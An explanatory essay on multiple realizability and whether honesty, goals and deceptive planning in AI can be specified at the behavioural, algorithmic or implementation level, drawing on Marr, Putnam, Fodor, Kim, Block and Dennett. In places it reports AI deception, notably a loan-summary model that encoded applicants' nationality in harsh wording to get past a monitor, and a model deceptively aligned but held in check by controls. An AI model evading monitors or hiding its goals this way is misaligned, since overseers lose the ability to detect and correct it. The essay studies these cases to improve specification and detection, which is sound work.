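# Multiple realizability and whether alignment properties can be specified at the algorithmic level

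## Levels of description and the properties to be specified

Multiple realizability is the possibility that systems that differ at a lower level of description still produce the same kind of state or function. For example, a spring-driven clock and a quartz clock both keep time. Philosophers have debated the idea since the 1960s, when Hilary Putnam, and after him Jerry Fodor, used it to deny that a mental state such as pain is one particular kind of brain state. The idea is now relevant to AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems whose goals match those their designers intend. Alignment researchers want systems to be honest and not to plan deceptions, but they have to define such properties before they can train or test for them. They could define honesty by a system's outputs, by the abstract procedure that generates those outputs, or by facts about the particular network that carries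 out the procedure. If many procedures can produce the same honest behaviour, and many networks can carry out the same procedure, these definitions will not pick out the same systems.

### One task, two methods, two machines

The usual vocabulary comes from the neuroscientist David Marr (1982), who held that fully understanding an information-processing device requires describing it at three levels. The computational level covers what the device computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how the device represents its input and output, and the steps that turn one into the other. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

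*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI consciousness, illustrates the levels with sorting. Bubble sort goes through a list comparing neighbours, swaps any pair in the wrong order, and repeats until a pass produces no swaps. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half, and combines the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. Starting from 4, 3, 2, 1, both methods end at 1, 2, 3, 4, but merge sort first produces the sorted halves 3, 4 and 1, 2, an arrangement that bubble sort never reaches from this list. If a laptop runs each method and a person does each by hand with numbered cards, the four resulting systems count as one at the computational level, two at the algorithmic level, and four at the implementation level, or more if the description distinguishes between laptops. The grain of a description is how finely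 it separates cases.

Chandaria and colleagues describe the relation between levels with two maps. The map *g* takes each physical implementation to the algorithm it carries out, and *h* takes each algorithm to the function it computes. The physical details therefore determine the algorithm, and the algorithm determines the function, but the reverse does not hold in either case because both maps are many-to-one.

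Multiple realizability can therefore arise between two pairs of levels, with opposite consequences for specifying a property at the algorithmic level. The first pair is function and algorithm. If many algorithms produce honest behaviour, a specification that names one of them will wrongly exclude systems that are honest but run a different algorithm, just as defining sorting as "what bubble sort does" would exclude merge sort. The second pair is algorithm and machinery. If many kinds of machinery can carry out one algorithm, an algorithmic specification has about the right generality. It covers both the laptop and the card-sorter, and engineers could carry it from one system to the next without starting again. Anyone who argues from the claim that honesty is multiply realizable therefore needs to specify which pair of levels they mean.

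Many algorithms can compute the same function, and how much this hinders specifying a property at the algorithmic level depends partly on how finely the specification distinguishes between algorithms. Bubble sort and merge sort are different algorithms, but both compare pairs of items, whereas radix sort groups items digit by digit without comparing them. An algorithmic specification could require only that the algorithm be a comparison sort, which would allow both bubble sort and merge sort but exclude radix sort.

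Multiple realizability does not imply that any algorithm can compute a given function, or that any physical system can run a given algorithm. Chandaria and colleagues, drawing on the philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, warn that evidence for several realizations is not evidence for realizability in any material. Marr was fond of a computer built from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, that played noughts and crosses by a method that cannot lose, but he also thought that some algorithms suit some machinery better than others. A brain has roughly ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, while a conventional computer has about as many connections as logic gates, so methods that do many things at once are easier to implement in brains than they were in the computers of his day. Merge sort needs machinery that can hold two partial lists and compare their front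 items, and a bucket of water left to itself does neither.

Marr's top level covers both what a system computes and why, so a purely behavioural definition, such as a table of inputs and outputs, captures only part of it. To explain why a cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them, Marr listed rules that shoppers find appropriate, among them that buying nothing costs nothing, that the order of the goods does not change the bill, and that a refund cancels a purchase. The rules he listed determine that the operation must be addition.

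The other qualification is that a table of inputs and outputs omits the steps of the computation. Sorting a thousand names can take bubble sort 499,500 comparisons, while merge sort needs fewer than 10,000. If both are stopped early, they leave different partly sorted lists. Marr observed that algorithms "tend to fail in radically different ways" when pushed to their limits, and he used such evidence from experiments on human vision to reject his own first model of how the brain combines the images from two eyes. He changed the algorithm but kept the computational theory. Observing enough behaviour under enough strain can thus provide evidence about the underlying algorithm.

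Some philosophers doubt that levels are separate layers. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they regard levels as simplifying abstractions within a single model of a mechanism. Even on this view, whoever writes a specification still has to decide how much of the mechanism to include.

### Two senses of "functional"

Writers on AI and writers on the mind both define deception, belief and the like "functionally", and they often mean different things by it.

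In much of the AI literature, "functional" refers to inputs, outputs and effects. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, class a signal as deceptive when the receiver forms a belief that differs from the sender's own, acts reasonably on it, and thereby actually or potentially benefits the sender. They set aside whether the sender intended anything. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) likewise calls a definition of deception functional because it depends on observable behaviour rather than internal mental states. That definition, by Francis Ward and colleagues, requires that the deceiver act intentionally and not believe the falsehood. Neither condition looks much like observable behaviour. When the paper adapts the definition to algorithms, it makes the conditions behavioural by interpreting acceptance of a proposition as acting as though it were true.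 Chen and colleagues need a similar interpretation, because their definition also mentions what the sender believes.

In the philosophy of mind the word has a richer sense, mainly because it includes relations between mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) describes functionalism as the doctrine that a mental state's causal relations to stimulation, to other mental states and to behaviour make it the kind of state it is. An early version of the theory modelled the mind on a machine table, a list of rules of the form "if the machine is in state *S<sub>i</sub>* and receives input *I<sub>j</sub>*, it goes into state *S<sub>k</sub>* and produces output *O<sub>l</sub>*". On this view, the belief that it will rain is a state that leads a person to take an umbrella if they also want to stay dry, rather than a simple disposition to take one.

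Functionalists adopted this richer notion because the leaner one had failed. Behaviourists had tried to define mental states as dispositions to behave, and critics replied that a skilled actor could have all the dispositions of someone in pain without feeling any. Bubble sort and merge sort are functionally identical on the leaner notion but differ on the richer one, because their intermediate states lead to one another in different ways. "Behavioural" is the clearer term for the input-output sense, and "causal role" for the philosophers' sense. Causal roles among internal states belong at Marr's algorithmic level, not at his computational level.

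### Where a neural network's algorithm might be

A neural network is a large arithmetic formula arranged in layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's output affects the next. When an input arrives, the units pass numbers forward from layer to layer. These numbers, called activations, change with every input. The weights are set by training, in which a program repeatedly scores the network's outputs and adjusts the weights slightly in whatever direction would have improved the score. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are first trained to predict the next word or part of a word in a text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Developers write the training procedure and choose what it rewards, but nobody writes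 the steps the finished network uses to reach an answer.

One can read a sorting program's algorithm from its source code, but it is not obvious where to find the algorithm of a trained network. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, discuss several candidates. Some earlier writers took the algorithmic level to be the learning algorithm, the procedure that adjusts the weights. This describes how the network was produced, and the same procedure can produce an honest or a dishonest model depending on the data. A second candidate is the forward pass, the exact sequence of multiplications and additions that turns an input into an output. It describes the trained network itself, but Davies and Khakzar call this application trivial because it reveals nothing about what the activations represent. The third candidate is the implicit algorithm, a shorter description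 in terms of meaningful representations and operations on them, which researchers have to discover by studying the network. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability by this task, as the translation of a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand. Anyone who proposes to specify honesty "at the algorithmic level" almost certainly means the implicit algorithm, so the proposal depends on such an algorithm existing.

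Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, place units and weights at the implementation level. The computer chips are at a still lower level, so the claim that one algorithm can have many implementations covers two different claims about networks. One is that the same weights can run on different chips, which is routine. The other is that networks with different weights can carry out the same implicit algorithm, which researchers have to establish case by case. Ku and colleagues concede that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. Researchers dispute whether a trained network runs one definite algorithm at all. The theory of causal abstraction is an attempt to make that question exact by defining when a simpler causal model correctly predicts the effects of interventions on a network.

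The top level is easier because people chose the training objective and can reason from it. Ku and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, counting the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29. This is presumably because it was trained to predict text, and 30 appears more often than 29 in ordinary text, although a number's frequency should be irrelevant to counting.

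### Goals, honesty and deception

The properties at issue need definitions loose enough for the rival views to disagree about them.

A goal is an outcome that a system steers towards even as its circumstances change. In *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023), Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, distinguishes goals that stay stable across contexts from short-lived aims, such as summarising a text when a user asks. The stable goals are the ones that matter for alignment. Apollo Research allows that a model may have no coherent goals, only preferences that particular contexts activate.

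Honesty, in the narrow sense, means asserting only what one believes to be true, so an honest system can still be wrong. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses the corresponding definition of lying, on which a model lies when it states something it believes to be false. A system that is honest in this sense could still mislead people by choosing which truths to mention.

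Strategic deception means causing false beliefs in others as a means to an end, guided by a model of what they believe. Smith and colleagues distinguish it from cruder kinds with examples from animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape and cannot stop doing so. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then go out to play. It may whine only because whining has opened the door before. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will conclude, and would act differently if the opponent seemed likely to conclude something else. If the dog keeps whining when its owner looks sceptical, that is some evidence that it whines out of habit.

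An AI system plans deceptively if, while producing its output, it represents what someone will come to believe and selects the output for that effect. Such a system would be in the poker player's position. It can be hard to tell whether a system is doing this, as Smith and colleagues illustrate with a model from work by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues. The model summarised loan applications, and a second copy of it read the summaries and decided on the loans. The synthetic training data favoured certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality outright. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got the information past the monitor. It might have been planning to conceal something, or it might have acquired a reflex of writing harshly about some nationalities without representing the monitor, and the summaries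 could read the same in both cases. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely because the training was so narrow, but they think that settling the matter would take further investigation.

### What a specification is for

Training, testing and verification each require something different from a specification of one of these properties. Training requires a score that a program or human rater can apply many times, which favours anything visible in the output. Testing requires a way to recognise the property in the cases examined, while verification requires grounds for confidence about cases that nobody has examined.

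Sorting illustrates the difference between testing a program and verifying it. A program can sort a thousand test lists correctly and still fail on the next. But if we can establish that it carries out merge sort, we can show that it sorts every finite list, because a list of one item is already in order and merging two ordered lists always yields an ordered list. Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction for networks. A network computes a function from a space of possible inputs *X*, and a behavioural evaluation samples a finite set *D* within *X*. They conclude that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent, and that a guarantee beyond the tested inputs requires analysis of the mechanism.

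This point is about evidence and does not settle what honesty is. A behavioural definition covers all of *X*, including inputs the system has never received. Someone could therefore define honesty entirely by behaviour and still want to inspect a network's internals, as the best available evidence of how it would behave on untested inputs. Likewise, someone who defines honesty by an internal process may have to rely on behaviour to detect it, as psychologists mostly do.

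### Defining by behaviour and by mechanism

Researchers often use one word for both a behavioural property and the mechanism behind it without noticing. The AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan has argued that they often talk past one another as a result. He distinguishes behavioural definitions, which group things by properties observable from outside, from mechanistic definitions, which group them by their internal workings.

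His clearest example is the induction head. Transformers, the standard design for language models, contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. If a text contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, an induction head helps the model predict B. Under the behavioural definition, an induction head is any head that scores highly on two measures of this copying when researchers feed the model repeated random sequences. Under the mechanistic definition, it is a head that does the copying by using an earlier head's output to find the position to copy from. The two definitions cover slightly different sets of heads. Even in very small language models, many heads that pass the behavioural test also implement other rules of thumb, and Chan finds that people who conflate the definitions think they understand far more about how large models work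 internally than they do.

Inner misalignment, roughly the case where training on a sound objective yields a system that pursues something else, can also be defined behaviourally or mechanistically. Under the behavioural definition, a system is misaligned if it acts competently in deployment but its conduct scores badly on the original training objective. Under the mechanistic definition, it is misaligned if the final goals represented inside it differ from the intended ones. This is much harder to check because it requires finding goals in a network, but finding such a difference would support more definite predictions of what the system will do.

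Chan sees advantages in both kinds of definition. Behavioural definitions are easier to apply, and they still work when people misunderstand the causes. People could identify fire by its heat and glow even while chemists wrongly thought it was the escape of a substance called phlogiston, and a definition in terms of phlogiston would only have hidden the mistake. Behavioural definitions also suit cases where the behaviour itself is what matters, such as an AI seizing power, whatever mechanism produced it. Mechanistic definitions are valuable mainly because they generalise. Someone who knows how an induction head works can predict what it will do with somewhat different text, and what will happen if researchers disable it. A shared mechanism is also better evidence than shared behaviour that a category is real and not a collection of things that merely look alike.

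Induction heads are a favourable example, however, because researchers had worked out the mechanism in small models before they adopted the behavioural test for larger ones. For deception, people have a word and plenty of cases but are still looking for a mechanism, so their position is closer to that of the chemists with phlogiston.

"Mechanistic" can also refer to either of Marr's two lower levels, the algorithmic or the implementational. "Find the last place this item occurred and copy what came next" is an algorithm that a person could follow with a pencil. "An attention head that uses an earlier head's output" refers to the parts of one kind of network. A mechanistic definition of deception could be at either level.

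A case from Apollo Research shows how far the definitions can diverge. Suppose a model has goals its designers would reject and would deceive them to pursue those goals, but their controls would certainly catch any deception, so the model always behaves as they intend. Apollo Research grants that this model may be safe in practice but still counts it as deceptively aligned. A definition based only on the model's actual behaviour would not. A behavioural definition would classify the model as Apollo Research does only if it also covered what the model would do if the controls lapsed.

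On the first of the three main views, alignment properties are patterns of behaviour, so a system that would respond honestly to every input, including those it never receives, is honest regardless of what happens inside it. On the second, they are kinds of algorithm, so a system has a goal or plans a deception when it performs the right kind of steps on the right kind of representations, regardless of which network or chip runs them. On the third, a specification must also cover some differences in weights or hardware between systems that run the same algorithm.

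## The argument from multiple realizability in the philosophy of mind

The argument began as an objection to the identity theory, which holds that each type of mental state is a type of physical state of the brain, much as temperature is the average kinetic energy of molecules. In *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), Putnam argued that the theory is probably false, though he accepted that such an identity is coherent. People can know they are in pain without knowing about their brains, but this does not refute the theory, because they can also know that a stove is hot without having heard of molecules.

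### Octopuses and machine tables

His argument can be set out in six steps.

1. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses can all be in pain, and so perhaps can creatures on other planets.
2. If pain is a kind of brain state, then there is some physical-chemical state that all these creatures are in whenever they are in pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in.
3. Their brains differ so much that there is probably no such state.
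4. So pain is probably not a kind of brain state.
5. Creatures in pain probably do share a functional organisation, a pattern in the way their sensory inputs, internal states and behaviour lead to one another.
6. So pain is probably a state of functional organisation.

Step 3 is an empirical claim, and Putnam recognized that it could be false. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, and ended up almost identical in structure. Evolution might likewise have produced the same physical basis for pain in every species that feels it. Putnam thought this unlikely, and identity theory also required a single physical basis for every other mental state. If hunger alone had a different physical basis in octopuses and mammals, the theory would fail. An identity theorist could still define "the mammal's state or the octopus's state" as a single physical state,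 but Putnam said that this "does not have to be taken seriously". He gave no reason, and the omission later became important.

He based step 5 on how people recognise such states. People call an animal thirsty only if it tends to look for something to drink and stops looking once it has drunk enough. Similar behaviour is some reason to expect similar functional organisation, and a much weaker reason to expect similar physical details.

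Putnam modelled functional organisation on a probabilistic automaton, a machine whose table gives the probability of each next state and output. The table describes each state only by these probabilities, so *S<sub>1</sub>* is whatever state leads to the other states and the outputs with the probabilities listed for it. Everything is an automaton under some description, so the theory has content only if it requires a particular kind of table. Putnam suggested that the organisation required for pain includes sensors that normally signal damage, some capacity to learn, and a preference ranking that puts the sensors' signals very low.

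Since a table lists next states as well as outputs, two systems can behave identically and have different tables. Suppose a drinks machine charges two coins. One design has two states. In the first, a coin produces nothing and moves the machine to the second, where another coin produces a drink and moves it back. Another design cycles through four states and releases a drink on the second and fourth coins. A customer inserting coins could not tell the two designs apart. The four-state machine also fits the two-state table if its first and third states are treated as one state, and its second and fourth as another. Putnam allowed that one system can realise many automata at once. A system therefore has a functional organisation only relative to a chosen description.

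Multiple realizability does not rule out behaviourism, the view that pain is a disposition to behave in certain ways, because creatures with different brains can share dispositions. Putnam therefore argued against behaviourism separately. He pointed out that nobody had managed to specify the right disposition except as the disposition to behave as if in pain, and that what a creature does about its pain depends on what else it believes and wants. He also imagined two animals with all their motor nerves cut, one of which has had its pain fibres cut too. Neither can move, so their actual and potential behaviour is the same, but only the one with intact pain fibres feels pain.

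### Laws about money

Jerry Fodor extended the argument from mental states to whole sciences. One science reduces to another most simply when its laws follow from the other's laws plus "bridge laws" that match their vocabularies. Millikan (1999), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, gives the example of cooks, who know that baking soda bubbles when they mix it with something sour. If baking soda is sodium bicarbonate, sourness is the presence of hydrogen ions, and the gas in the bubbles is carbon dioxide, then the cooks' law follows from chemistry.

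Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, put this schematically. A law of some science other than basic physics can be written *S<sub>1</sub>x → S<sub>2</sub>x*, meaning that *S<sub>1</sub>* situations bring about *S<sub>2</sub>* situations. It reduces to physics if *S<sub>1</sub>x ↔ P<sub>1</sub>x* and *S<sub>2</sub>x ↔ P<sub>2</sub>x* are bridge laws and *P<sub>1</sub>x → P<sub>2</sub>x* is a law of physics. Each *P* must be a physical kind, roughly a category that figures in physical laws. Things are often moved to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but no laws cover such events, so they do not form a kind.

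Fodor's example was Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good. If coins of equal face value differ in metal content, people spend the worse ones and hoard the better. Every payment is a physical event, but people pay with strings of shell beads, dollar bills or signed cheques, so a physical description covering all payments would be a long list joined by "or". Fodor thought it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale" if that list matched a physical kind. He expected psychology to relate to neurology as economics relates to physics. He still held that each particular pain is a physical event, and denied only that psychological kinds correspond to physical kinds.

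Fodor argued that a reductionist cannot use the long list itself as the physical side of the bridge law, because joining laws with "or" does not produce another law. For example, it is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates, and a law that friction produces heat. It is also true that anything that is either sunlight on green plants or friction produces either carbohydrates or heat, but this is not a law.

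His account also explains why the laws of economics and psychology have exceptions, while those of physics, he assumed, do not. If one physical realiser of *S<sub>1</sub>* has no lawful connection to any realiser of *S<sub>2</sub>*, the higher-level law will fail in that case, and the lower-level science can explain why. Economists could remove the exceptions by treating each physical sort of money as a separate kind, but they would then have no laws about money in general.

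### Identities for one species at a time

Step 2 assumes that if pain is a physical state, it must be the same one in every creature. David Lewis denied this. As Block summarizes the reasoning in *The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground*, if analysis shows that pain is the state with causal role *R*, and scientists find that brain state *B* has role *R*, then pain is *B*. Lewis regarded such identities as contingent, since a different state might have filled the role. Pain could be one physical state in humans and another in Martians, just as the captain of one team is one person and the captain of another team is someone else.

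In *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain*, Alward describes Lewis's Martians, who feel pain when cavities in their feet inflate, whereas humans feel it when certain nerve fibres are active. Lewis also wanted to allow for a madman whose pain has none of the usual causes and effects. He therefore made the causal role relative to a population, so the madman is in pain because he is in the state that fills the role in most human beings. Oddly, this means that if enough other people changed so that the state usually did something else, the madman would no longer be in pain, although nothing in him had changed.

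### Jade

In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, Kim (1992) accepted that mental states can be identical to physical states within a species or type of structure, and asked what then remains of pain in general. Suppose pain is realised by the neural state *N<sub>h</sub>* in humans, *N<sub>r</sub>* in reptiles and *N<sub>m</sub>* in Martians, and that these are the only possibilities. Then, as a matter of natural law, a creature is in pain exactly when it is in the state *N*, defined as *N<sub>h</sub>* or *N<sub>r</sub>* or *N<sub>m</sub>*. Putnam and Fodor thought *N* too mixed to be a scientific kind. Kim asked why pain is any less mixed, since it occurs exactly when *N* does.

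Kim's example was jade, which turned out to be two minerals with different molecular structures, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose millions of samples have supported the claim that jade is green, but every sample turns out to have been jadeite. The samples still support the claim that jadeite is green just as strongly, but they provide no evidence about nephrite. Philosophers call a category projectible if finding a property in some of its members gives reason to expect it in the next one, and Kim concluded that jade is not projectible. A category can be projectible even if it is described with an "or". Every emerald is either African or non-African, and people still generalise safely from one group to the other because the stones are alike in the relevant ways.

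Suppose psychologists have confirmed in humans that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. On Kim's view, this is true of humans because of how human brains are wired. If Martians are wired differently, the human data give no reason to expect that such pains would make them anxious. He supported this with the principle that a particular instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realises it on that occasion. He thought that denying this principle means accepting causal powers at the higher level that nothing at the lower level explains.

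This leaves Putnam and Fodor with a dilemma. If *N* is a kind, a bridge law can connect it to pain, and multiple realizability no longer blocks reduction. If *N* is not a kind, then neither is pain, and there are separate sciences of human, reptilian and Martian pain rather than one general science. Millikan similarly argues that human, Martian and robot psychology would be different sciences. Kim adds that even a single species might be too broad. In his view, human psychology is possible because human brains happen to be similar enough, and if they were not, each person's psychology would still reduce to that person's neurobiology.

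### How different can the realisers be?

Fodor replied to Kim in 1997, in *Special Sciences: Still Autonomous after All These Years*. *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (Block, 1996), written for the same volume, describes Fodor's reply as separating closed lists from open ones. The list of things that could be jade is closed, because only jadeite and nephrite qualify. The list of things that could realise pain is open, because silicon creatures might feel pain even if none exist. Block thought that this distinction helps Kim, and he seems to be right, because an open list is if anything a worse basis for generalising than a list of two minerals. Loewer (2009) takes the title *Why is there anything except physics?* from a question that Fodor raised while defending his view against Kim. It is a fair question: why should mechanisms with so little in common produce the same regularities?

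Block's own answer starts from what he called the Disney Principle: the laws of nature restrict the ways of building something that does a given job, so its realisers cannot differ without limit. Teacups think and talk in Disney films, but anything that really thinks needs more structure than a teacup, and probably cannot consist entirely of gas. Within those limits, evolution, learning and deliberate design push different systems towards similar solutions. Eyes that evolved separately, for example, all have to carry light to a sensitive surface without scrambling it, and few materials are transparent enough for that.

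Block therefore distinguished between properties that come from the demands of a task and properties that come from a particular way of doing it. As an example of the first kind, he cited the psychologist Roger Shepard's work on how animals and people generalise from one stimulus to others, which covered cases from pigeons seeing colours to people hearing Morse code. Shepard found that the probability of generalising falls off exponentially with distance in a suitably defined psychological space. He also showed that, given simple assumptions about a creature's needs and surroundings, a good engineer would build in this curve. Block expected the next evolved perceiver we encounter to show the same curve, and even an artificial one to do so.

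For the second, he described an odd effect that US Air Force dentists noticed in the Second World War. Pilots in unpressurised aircraft felt again the pain of old dental work that had been done without local anaesthetic. Expanding sinuses can hardly have played that part in human evolution, so there is little reason to expect the same effect in a creature whose pain works differently.

Block concluded that kinds are relative and come in degrees. Perception, for example, is a good kind for generalising about Shepard's curve but a poor one for predicting where people feel a missing hand. This seems a better answer to Kim than Fodor's, because it replaces a yes-or-no question about pain with separate questions about what one wants to predict. But it offers limited reassurance, because Block admitted that nobody knows how tightly nature restricts the ways of making a mind. He also warned that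 similar purposes often produce only superficial similarity, as with pens, which are designed not to dissolve in ink but have no deep science in common.

### Putting deception in the place of pain

Putnam's first step, applied to planning a deception, is the claim that systems with different weights or hardware can have this property. If any network has it, the claim is easy to establish for weights. An engineer can reorder the units within a layer, along with their connections, which changes the list of weights but not the computation. The same network can also run on another type of chip, so the hardware can differ too.

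The claim is less secure for networks that developers trained separately, because we cannot assume that two unrelated networks both plan deceptions in the way Putnam could assume that octopuses feel pain. The model that wrote harsh loan summaries, for example, may only have acquired a habit. Finding many networks that mislead people therefore does not yet show that deceptive planning has different realisers.

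The second step requires any physical definition to cover every deceptive planner and nothing else. Developers could adapt Lewis's reply and say that deceptive planning *in this model* is a certain pattern of activations, without making any claim about other models. That may be all they need to monitor a single system. But they can call the pattern deceptive planning only because of what it does in the model, so they are already using a higher-level specification to choose it. They would also have to check the identification again after further training, which could give the same pattern a different role.

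The third step, that there is no shared lower-level state, clearly holds for exact lists of weights and for particular chips, but it is much less clear for looser features of implementation. Unrelated networks might develop similar internal structures, as octopuses and mammals evolved similar eyes. Some philosophers doubt that realisers differ as much as Putnam supposed, even in nature. Rosenberg (2001) notes in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences* that Lawrence Shapiro denies that multiple realization is widespread. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale have also challenged the evidence from brains. So the fourth step supports the limited conclusion that deceptive planning is not a particular set of weights or piece of hardware.

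The argument does not help us choose between an algorithmic and a behavioural specification. Deceptive planners with different weights may share an algorithm, but they may also share a pattern of behaviour, since systems that run the same algorithm compute the same function. The first four steps are compatible with both specifications. To conclude in favour of functional organisation, one needs Putnam's separate arguments against behaviourism, and some of these transfer to alignment better than others.

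His point about other beliefs and wants applies best to alignment. A deceptive planner that expects to be caught may tell the truth, so no single kind of output identifies it. A behaviourist can respond by including what the system would say if it did not expect to be caught, but it is hard to list the relevant conditions without mentioning what the system believes.

The animals with cut nerves are a less persuasive model for deception. Pain matters to the animal that has it, whether or not anyone can tell. A network that could never affect anyone through its outputs would deceive nobody. Someone who objects to deception because of its effect on victims could reasonably say that nothing important remains. Someone who worries that the outputs might later be reconnected would disagree, but that worry is about the network's future behaviour.

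One can also apply Putnam's argument one level up, replacing "brain state" with "algorithm". If systems with different algorithms can be deceptive, then deception is not a kind of algorithm. Whether they can depends on how we define deception. If it is any signal that misleads a receiver to the sender's benefit, then a stick insect and a poker player are both deceptive but share no interesting algorithm, so an algorithmic specification fails. If deception requires planning, the stick insect is not deceptive. The remaining cases, described coarsely enough, share an algorithm that predicts what the audience will believe after each possible message and uses that prediction to choose one. Accepting the argument's first premise therefore means choosing a definition that already settles whether deception can be specified algorithmically.

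The specification has to be coarse-grained for another reason. Kim points out that if a theory defines each mental state by its place in a creature's total psychology, humans and Martians can share a state only if the same total psychology is true of both. Similarly, a specification of deceptive planning that depended on everything else a model represents would apply to that model and perhaps to no other. To cover other models, it has to pick out a few transitions in the machine table and ignore the rest.

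### Carrying findings from one model to another

Kim's worry about jade applies when researchers generalise from similar models. Suppose they train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a piece of information from a network's activations, and it detects deceptive planning in one model. They then repeat the work on forty more models and it succeeds every time. If developers made all forty by further training the same original network, the result may not hold for models with other origins, just as a finding from forty pieces of jadeite may not hold for nephrite. Success on a few models with different designs and training histories would be better evidence that the method generalises than success on another forty models derived from the same network.

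Block's distinction suggests which findings should generalize most widely. A system that chooses a message for its effect on a listener's beliefs should tend to change the message when it learns that the listener already knows the truth. This should hold for deceptive planners generally because it follows fairly directly from what such planning is, which also means it is not much of a discovery. The network layer that represents the prediction about the listener, however, could easily be a peculiarity of one model, like the pilots' toothache.

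The findings that safety researchers most want lie between these extremes, such as whether a model that asserts a falsehood also keeps a usable record of the truth, or whether training a model out of one form of deception reduces the others. Neither answer follows from the definition of deceptive planning. Similar training data and network designs might push models towards the same solution, as evolution produced similar eyes in separate lineages, or the models might share only a function, as pens do.

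If such findings do not carry over, Kim's alternative is a separate science for each type of structure, which here might mean each family of models. Researchers could still do good work within a family, as psychologists do within the human species. But developers redesign networks far faster than brains evolve, and researchers might have to start again after each redesign. An algorithmic specification would still be useful, because researchers would know what to look for in the new model, even if they could not use what they learned from the old one to locate it.

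## The view that alignment properties are patterns of behaviour

People want AI systems to be honest because they act on what the systems tell them. If an applicant is refused a loan because a model described her harshly, the result for her is the same whether the model was concealing something or had merely picked up a habit. A system that would tell the truth in every situation it could face would mislead nobody who relied on it, so the behavioural view counts it as honest whatever its activations are. The view also defines having a goal and planning a deception by behaviour alone. On this view, a system could even draft a lie before answering, much as a chess player considers bad moves in order to reject them, and still be honest if it always discarded the lie.

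The view also suits testers, because an outsider can already question a model through the same interface as any customer, without access to its weights or a theory of how it works.

A behavioural definition applies to systems of any design, so multiple realizability is no threat to it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise behavioural measures of goals but concede this point, and they report an experiment against defining goals by a system's internal properties. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. Because it used raw weights, the result counts against defining a goal by weights but is little evidence about whether a goal can be defined by an algorithm.

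### The chess program's queen

The best-known philosophical support for the view comes from Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting a chess computer's moves. The first is to trace the currents through its circuits, and the second is to work out what its program is designed to do at each step. The third, which he called the intentional stance, is to assume that the computer wants to win, knows the rules and the position, and will choose a sensible move. Only the third is practical for an opponent at the board. Dennett held that having beliefs and goals just means being a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts.

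Dennett reported that the designer of one chess program said a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because an opponent who accepted it could count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet none of the program's many explicit representations amounted to "get the queen out early". A program could acquire this tendency by scoring positions according to how many squares its pieces can reach, or by copying the openings of reckless players. In either case, an engineer would find no stored desire to bring the queen out early, but an opponent would still be wise to plan for it.

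Knowing the program's internals still helps with prediction in this example. Someone who knew about the scoring rule could predict more than the opponent could, for instance that the queen will stay on its starting square when it would have few squares to move to. The rule explains the tendency, but it is not a truer version of the tendency. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes intervention-based tests to separate systems that store goal information from those that only appear to have goals. But if a system appeared to have goals under every condition, Dennett would not accept that anything was missing.

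### Scoring a mouse

"Reliably predicts" is vague, but *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a numerical score. The score measures how much better we can predict an agent's choices by assuming it pursues a particular utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a value) than by guessing at random.

An agent can pursue a goal clumsily, so the second prediction has to allow for different levels of competence. For each average utility that an agent could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that achieves it while otherwise being as random as possible. (A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation.) When there is a single decision, such a policy chooses each option *d* with probability proportional to *e*<sup>*βU*(*d*)</sup>, where *U*(*d*) is the utility to expect from *d* and *β* measures competence. At *β*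 = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as *β* grows it chooses the best option more and more reliably. If there are *n* options, the score is

the average of log *P<sub>β</sub>*(choice) − log(1/*n*),

using whichever *β* predicts the agent best. With several decisions, the scores add up.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and turns towards it 80% of the time. Let reaching the cheese be worth +1 and missing it −1. The predicted probability of turning towards the cheese is *e<sup>β</sup>*/(*e<sup>β</sup>* + *e*<sup>−*β*</sup>), which equals 0.8 when *β* is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. With logarithms to base 2, the average log-probability of the mouse's actual choices is

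0.8 × log<sub>2</sub> 0.8 + 0.2 × log<sub>2</sub> 0.2 ≈ −0.72.

A coin toss gives log<sub>2</sub> 0.5 = −1, so the mouse scores −0.72 − (−1) = 0.28 bits. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms and get 0.19.) A mouse that always turned towards the cheese would score 1 bit, and one that turned at random would score 0.

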